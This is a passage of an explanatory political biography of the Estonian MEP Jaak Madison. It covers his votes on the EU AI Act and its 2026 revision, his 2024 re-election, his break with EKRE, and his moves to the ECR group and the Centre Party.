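The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists everyone who voted in the committees on 11 May, and Madison is not among them. He was only a substitute on LIBE, so his absence is not evidence that he opposed the report or avoided the vote. Lacapelle and three other National Rally members voted for the report. Five ID members abstained: three from the League, one from AfD, and Vistisen. Of the Estonians, Marina Kaljurand and Yana Toom voted in favour and Ansip abstained.

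HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists 28 separate votes on parts of the text at the 14 June plenary, ten of them on Article 5, which contains the banned uses. A member could therefore support the Act as a whole while voting for exceptions to the ban on facial recognition, or the reverse. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position and confirm ban on remote biometric* gives the overall result and reports that negotiations with the Council began that evening. The totals do not show how Madison voted, and his group, ID, is a poor guide to his vote because it had split in committee a month earlier.

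The same difficulty applies to the committee vote of 13 February 2024. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the totals and says the last round of talks in December took more than 37 hours, but it does not name the voters. Madison was still a LIBE substitute, so he may not have had a vote.

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists Madison among the 41 ID members who voted for the Act on 13 March 2024. Ivan David of the Czech Republic was the only ID member to vote against it, and 11 abstained: the nine AfD members present, Susanna Ceccardi of the League and Marco Zanni, the group's chair. Four of the five ID members who had abstained in committee in May 2023 voted in favour.

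Madison voted for the Act, as did most of Parliament and five of the other six Estonian MEPs. The sixth, Toom, abstained. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 77% of the ID members who took part voted for it, a higher share than in ECR (64%). The Left was the only group in which most members voted against.

Anderson's explanation of the AfD's abstention shows that ID members could share some concerns about the Act and still vote differently. The article called the Act imprecise and warned that too much regulation would make Europe fall further behind. It also said that rejecting the Act would have left high-risk technologies without rules, which was a reason not to vote against it. Members who accepted both criticisms could still have supported the Act for the same reason.

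In the vote immediately before the one on the AI Act, Madison opposed the European Media Freedom Act, which set common rules to protect journalists and media independence. Both laws relied on the EU's powers over the single market, so his objection to a stronger EU cannot by itself explain why he voted differently on them.

His support for the AI Act fit one part of his earlier argument. In 2019 he had wanted the EU to return to trade and economic cooperation, and common product rules are central to a single market. But the Act also gave the Commission direct powers to supervise general-purpose models and fine their developers, which is harder to reconcile with EKRE's complaint that the Commission already had too much power.

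### The 2026 revision

Parliament returned to the Act in 2026, when Madison belonged to the ECR group. The Commission had proposed changes to the Act as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital rules. The proposal would delay most of the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026.

On 26 March 2026, Parliament adopted its position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, MEPs wanted clear new dates for the high-risk rules, more flexibility for companies, and lighter obligations for products that other EU laws already regulated. They also wanted to ban "nudifier" systems, which create fake nude images of real people. Parliament approved the revision at first reading on 16 June, in the European Parliament's *Tehisintellekti käsitlevate ühtlustatud õigusnormide (tehisintellekti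 käsitlev digivaldkonna koondpakett) rakendamise lihtsustamine* (2026).

LIBE and the Internal Market Committee again shared responsibility. Madison sat on neither; MP of the Week's *Jaak MADISON* (2026) lists him on the committees for foreign affairs and international trade. Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* does not list him among the negotiators. The Polish MEP Piotr Müller represented ECR in the Internal Market Committee. Its rapporteur was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who had voted against the committees' original report in May 2023.

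The ECR Group's *ECR backs AI omnibus but warns Europe still needs a competitiveness push* welcomed the committees' compromise as a step in the right direction but said it did too little to help European companies compete. Madison's own votes in March and June 2026 are not established.

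## The 2024 election and the move to the Centre Party

Madison won a second term in the European Parliament on 9 June 2024. He left EKRE three days later, then joined the ECR group in July and the Centre Party in August. By 2026 he was one of the party's deputy chairs and planned to run in the Riigikogu election of March 2027.

### Votes and seats

EKRE put its chairman, Martin Helme, first on its list and Madison ninth and last, according to Valimised.ee's *National Electoral Committee registered 71 candidates for European Parliament elections* (2024). The order did not affect who won, because each vote for a candidate also counts for the party, and the party's seats go to its candidates with the most personal votes. Last place was not necessarily a snub, since Madison had also been last in 2019, and in 2024 Isamaa put the former prime minister Jüri Ratas last and the Centre Party did the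 same with Yana Toom, who was already an MEP.

Estonia allocates its seven European Parliament seats by the d'Hondt method. Officials divide each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and the seven highest results each earn a seat. The table shows this calculation using the vote shares from the European Parliament's *Results by national party* (2024).

| Party | Share of vote (%) | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Seats |
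|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isamaa | 21.5 (1st seat) | 10.75 (6th seat) | 7.17 | 2 |
| Social Democrats | 19.3 (2nd seat) | 9.65 (7th seat) | 6.43 | 2 |
| Reform Party | 17.9 (3rd seat) | 8.95 | 5.97 | 1 |
| EKRE | 14.8 (4th seat) | 7.40 | 4.93 | 1 |
| Centre Party | 12.4 (5th seat) | 6.20 | 4.13 | 1 |

The next party, Parempoolsed, had 6.8% of the vote and won no seats. EKRE's one seat was safe, but the party would have had to overtake the Social Democrats to win a second.

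Madison won 32,845 personal votes in the official count, a figure that the mathematician Pukelsheim (2025) also uses in *The 2024 European Parliament Elections*. Postimees' *SDE, Isamaa both secure 2 seats in European Parliament* gives 32,868, and its totals for the other six winners also differ slightly, because it used the early count. The electoral office still described the results as preliminary on 10 June in Valimised.ee's *The mandates of the European Parliament elections have been distributed* (2024). Madison received 60.2% of EKRE's 54,580 votes, up from 54% in 2019. Only Marina Kaljurand, Urmas Paet and Ratas won more personal votes nationwide. EKRE won 12,315 more votes than in 2019, and about four fifths of the increase went to Madison.

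### The split in EKRE

EKRE was due to elect its chairman at a congress in Jõhvi on 16 June, a week after the European election. Silver Kuusik, who led the party in Tartu, was standing against Helme, who called the challenge an attempted coup. EKRE had won 17 seats in the 2023 Riigikogu election and remained in opposition, and its members had argued since then about whether to change tactics to return to government.

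The party's board met on 11 June. It first voted eight to six, with one abstention, to expel Helle Kullerkupp, who led the party in the Pärnu district. After four and a half hours, Madison left for a television interview, in which he rejected the word "coup" and said that he, Helme and Kuusik shared basic values. When he returned, he learned that the board had also expelled Kuusik and two members of the Riigikogu, Jaak Valge and the former speaker Henn Põlluaas.

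In a statement published by ERR News that night, Madison called this the party's "night of the long knives", the usual name for Hitler's 1934 purge of his own movement. He said certain leaders had decided the outcome in advance because they feared losing control at the congress. He left EKRE on 12 June, saying that his worldview had not changed and that he was not joining another party "at the moment".

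More than 250 members left after the expulsions, according to ERR News' *Alar Laneman quits EKRE, Leo Kunnas the party's Riigikogu group*. EKRE's group in the Riigikogu fell from 17 members to 11, although one of the six it lost, Kalle Grünthal, had already run in the European election as an independent. Mart Helme, the former chairman, said that the party had destroyed a network that "certain forces" had used to infiltrate it, and hinted at links to the security services. ERR's account of his remarks contains no evidence for this.

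Madison kept his seat because seats in the European Parliament belong to the people elected to them. EU law protects MEPs from binding instructions, and changing party does not end their term. He accepted that many people had voted for him as EKRE's candidate, but maintained that most had supported his work and views, which the election result cannot confirm. The result does show that he and EKRE needed each other's votes to win the seat. Without his votes, EKRE would have had 21,735, too few for a seat. If he had run as an independent and won the same 32,845 votes, he would have lost the last seat to the Reform Party by 162 votes, because half of Reform's total was 33,007.

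Madison said money was another cause of the break. He said leading members had accused him of not bringing enough money to the party from Brussels, and that they meant his refusal to use the European Parliament's staff budget to hire people who would really work for EKRE in Estonia. The Parliament's rules forbid this, and he would have had to repay the salaries himself. He added that he had donated more to EKRE over ten years than Martin Helme had, including €7,500 the previous December.

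Helme gave a different explanation in an interview with ERR, calling Madison an unprincipled chancer. He said EKRE had considered dropping Madison from its European list in November 2023 but kept him because it would have struggled to explain his removal to members and voters. Helme now thought keeping him had been a mistake.

Madison replied that Helme was the adventurer. According to ERR News, he claimed that in March and April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, EKRE had a real chance to revive its earlier coalition with the Centre Party and Isamaa. He said this failed because Helme insisted on becoming prime minister and on dismissing the heads of five security agencies. The Reform Party therefore stayed in office and won the 2023 election, partly because voters supported the government during a security crisis.

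The three parties had won a majority in 2019, so they had enough seats for such a coalition, but the Centre Party was governing with Reform in the spring of 2022 and would have had to leave that government first. Even if Madison's account is accurate, it does not explain why he left only in 2024. He stayed in the party for two more years and was still defending its unity on television on the night of the expulsions. Helme's account does not reflect well on EKRE's leaders either, because if they already thought Madison unprincipled in November, they put him on the list in April for the votes he would bring.

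### From ID to ECR

Madison also had to choose a political group in the new Parliament. On 30 June the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, announced a new alliance, Patriots for Europe, with Austria's FPÖ and the Czech party ANO. Madison said on 1 July that he would stay in ID, but he joined ECR on 4 July.

ID had collapsed in the meantime. Genovese (2024), in *European Parliament*, reported on 4 July that ID no longer had enough members to form a group because they were moving to ECR or the Patriots. France's National Rally joined the Patriots, and the party's president, Jordan Bardella, became the group's chairman. OSW (2024) described the new group as ID in another form, with Orbán's Fidesz, ANO and Spain's Vox but without Alternative for Germany, which ID had expelled shortly before the election. The Patriots had 84 of the 720 seats.

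Madison agreed with much of the Patriots' programme. ABC News' *Far-right groups from France and Hungary to lead a new political force* reports that, at the group's launch, its leaders opposed the concentration of power in Brussels and called for better protection of Europe's borders. But Madison objected to how its leaders had formed the group and to its members' policy on Russia. According to Via Baltica, he said that Orbán and Marine Le Pen had "decided to sink" ID without consulting the smaller countries.

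Orbán's government refused to send weapons to Ukraine and had repeatedly delayed EU sanctions on Russia. On 5 July, the day after Madison joined ECR, Orbán met Vladimir Putin in Moscow. An Estonian politician would have found it hard to defend sitting in a group with Orbán's party. But Madison had sat with the National Rally and the FPÖ for five years despite their ties to Russia. Orbán's position on Russia therefore better explains why Madison chose ECR over the Patriots than why he left ID, which was disappearing anyway.

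ECR's two largest parties, Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy and Poland's Law and Justice, supported Ukraine. The ECR Group welcomed Madison, who had been EKRE's only MEP, as an independent and said he brought its membership to 84. Vox's six MEPs then left ECR for the Patriots, making ECR the fourth-largest group.

The move ended the isolation that had limited Madison in ID. In January 2026 he told ERR News that ECR had more influence than ever because the centre-right EPP needed its votes to change climate and migration policy. He cited a December 2025 vote to start negotiations on a longer list of "safe" countries to which member states could return migrants. The EPP, ECR and the Patriots voted in favour.

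He was right that the EPP needed ECR to pass such measures with the right alone. But the three groups had about 350 seats at the start of the term, some 11 short of a majority, so they also needed other votes. The EPP could still work with the Socialists and liberals when it preferred, so ECR's influence depended largely on the EPP's choice of partners.

### The Centre Party

Madison joined the Centre Party on 22 August 2024 (some lists of MEPs wrongly give June). Põlluaas had joined a new party, the Estonian Nationalists and Conservatives, two weeks earlier. Madison had raised the possibility of a new national-conservative movement when he left EKRE, but he chose a large, established party instead. The Centre Party was in difficulty, having lost many prominent members, including Ratas, and come fifth in the European election.

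In the Centre Party's announcement (2024), its leader, Mihhail Kõlvart, said that Madison would help it resist EU policies that Reform-led governments had accepted too readily. Madison praised the party's plans to protect Estonia's sovereignty and save its economy. The party also gained a second MEP without winning another seat, and he was popular with Estonian-speaking voters. Madison gained a national organisation and a leading position in it. His interviewer at ERR later suggested that he would probably not have become a deputy chair if he had joined Isamaa.

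Many of the Centre Party's traditional voters were Russian speakers, the group most affected by Madison's 2018 proposal to end residence rights for people who remained stateless. By January 2026 he was saying that the party defended people whatever language they spoke at home, but that every child had to learn Estonian properly. He said that sympathy for Russia was a matter of mentality, not language. This message was more conciliatory than his 2018 proposal, but he did not say whether he had abandoned the proposal.

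Madison wanted to change who voted for the Centre Party. He said that its support among Estonian speakers had more than tripled since the summer of 2024, and that winning 15% of them would give it about 25% nationally. By his figures, at least ten of those percentage points would have to come from other voters, most of them Russian speakers. He therefore needed to attract people who shared his views on the nation state without losing the party's existing supporters.

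The 2025 local election in Tallinn showed little about whether those supporters had accepted Madison. He won nearly 1,000 votes in the city-centre district, fewer than Andrei Kante, a Centre Party colleague well known to Russian speakers. Madison pointed out that Kante had been a deputy mayor and that his own base was in Järva and Viljandi counties. Some of Madison's former voters had told him that he had betrayed them by joining the Centre Party.

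Madison was EKRE's largest donor in the quarter he changed parties. He gave it €5,900, a fifth of its donations for July to September 2024, and gave the Centre Party nothing, according to ERR News' *Center's Jaak Madison makes largest donation to EKRE*. The money probably related to the European campaign, since all six donors named in the article, including Helme and Põlluaas, had been candidates on EKRE's list, and together they gave about 84% of the total. The donation is therefore weak evidence that he remained loyal to EKRE.

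### From the European liberals to ECR

The Centre Party's MEP, Yana Toom, sat with the liberal group Renew Europe. The party itself also belonged to ALDE, an alliance of liberal parties that is separate from the parliamentary group. On the morning Madison joined, the party's board asked its council to reconsider which parliamentary group suited it best.

The Centre Party's council voted on 14 September 2024 to leave ALDE after about twenty years. In its statement, the party said that ALDE wanted a more federal Europe, an end to unanimity in foreign policy and EU-wide election lists, all of which the party opposed. It also objected to ALDE's policies on immigration and climate, and to sharing an alliance with the Reform Party, its main rival in Estonia.

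Madison had long opposed federalism and majority voting, but he did not bring these views to the Centre Party. The council based its objections partly on the programme for the June election, which the party had adopted while he was still in EKRE. His arrival probably made the break easier, since the party now had an MEP in another group, but its positions had already moved away from ALDE's.

Toom remained in Renew Europe, so the party's two MEPs could vote on opposite sides. They differed over the safe countries list and over the American operation that seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Toom said the operation clearly violated international law. Madison told ERR that Estonia should not lecture the United States, which he said paid more than two thirds of NATO's budget. That figure is closer to the American share of the allies' total defence spending; the United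 States pays about a sixth of NATO's common budget. Madison said voters should judge the Centre Party by its official programme, not by one member.

The Centre Party's council decided in March 2026 to join the ECR party, and membership took effect on 26 November, according to *Eesti Keskerakond liitus Euroopa Konservatiivide ja Reformistidega* (2026) in the party's newspaper, Kesknädal. Kõlvart and Madison had met Meloni in Rome in December 2024. Madison said that ECR shared the Centre Party's view that a strong Europe depends on sovereign member states. He also called for less regulation and rejected climate policies that made people poorer or endangered energy supplies.

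### Current positions and plans

Madison is a full member of the committees on Foreign Affairs and International Trade and of the delegation for relations with China, according to his European Parliament profile. He is a substitute on the delegation for relations with the United States. He no longer sits on LIBE, although migration remains one of his main subjects.

In the January 2026 interview, Madison said that fellow MEPs who submit "dozens or even hundreds of amendments" have almost no political effect. His own name appeared on 954 amendments in his first term. He said he now preferred to contribute where he could be useful and to concentrate on helping his party win national elections.

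On immigration, he said in January that most people arriving in Europe were not refugees but illegal immigrants seeking a better life. He called their motives understandable but said Europe could not take everyone. He used much harsher language in October, when commenting on unrest in France. Kesknädal quoted him as calling it a war of "barbarians" against Europe's Christian civilisation. He said most of the rioters were first- and second-generation immigrants from North Africa and the Middle East, and blamed decades of multicultural policy. The article included no figures to support his description of the rioters.

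The paper also named the Reform Party and the Social Democrats as the main supporters of "uncontrolled" immigration in Estonia. This is misleading about Reform's record, since Reform-led governments kept the annual immigration quota, with exemptions. In 2019 Madison had defended the quota mainly as protection for Estonian wages, but his comments on France were about culture and public order.

The next Riigikogu election is on 7 March 2027, according to Valimised.ee's *Riigikogu Elections 2027*. Madison said in January 2026 that he would run. He wanted the campaign to focus on the economy, security, the birth rate and rural life, and he also supported changing the constitution so that voters elect the president directly. Nominations close on 21 January 2027 and the electoral committee must register candidates by 26 January, according to Valimised.ee, so his candidacy was not yet official in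 early December 2026.

Leo Kunnas, who left EKRE's Riigikogu group during the 2024 split, has also turned to the Centre Party and plans to run on its list, as does another independent, Meelis Kiili, according to Daily Baltic's *Kiili and Kunnas to run for Centre Party in parliamentary election* (2026). Kiili said he would not join the party.

Madison said he would "most likely" be happy to leave Brussels if the Centre Party won or entered government. He cannot sit in both the Estonian and European parliaments. When Kõlvart gave up the European seat he had won in 2024, it passed to Toom, another candidate on the Centre Party's list. Madison won his seat on EKRE's list, so if he leaves, it will go to one of EKRE's candidates and the Centre Party will lose an MEP.
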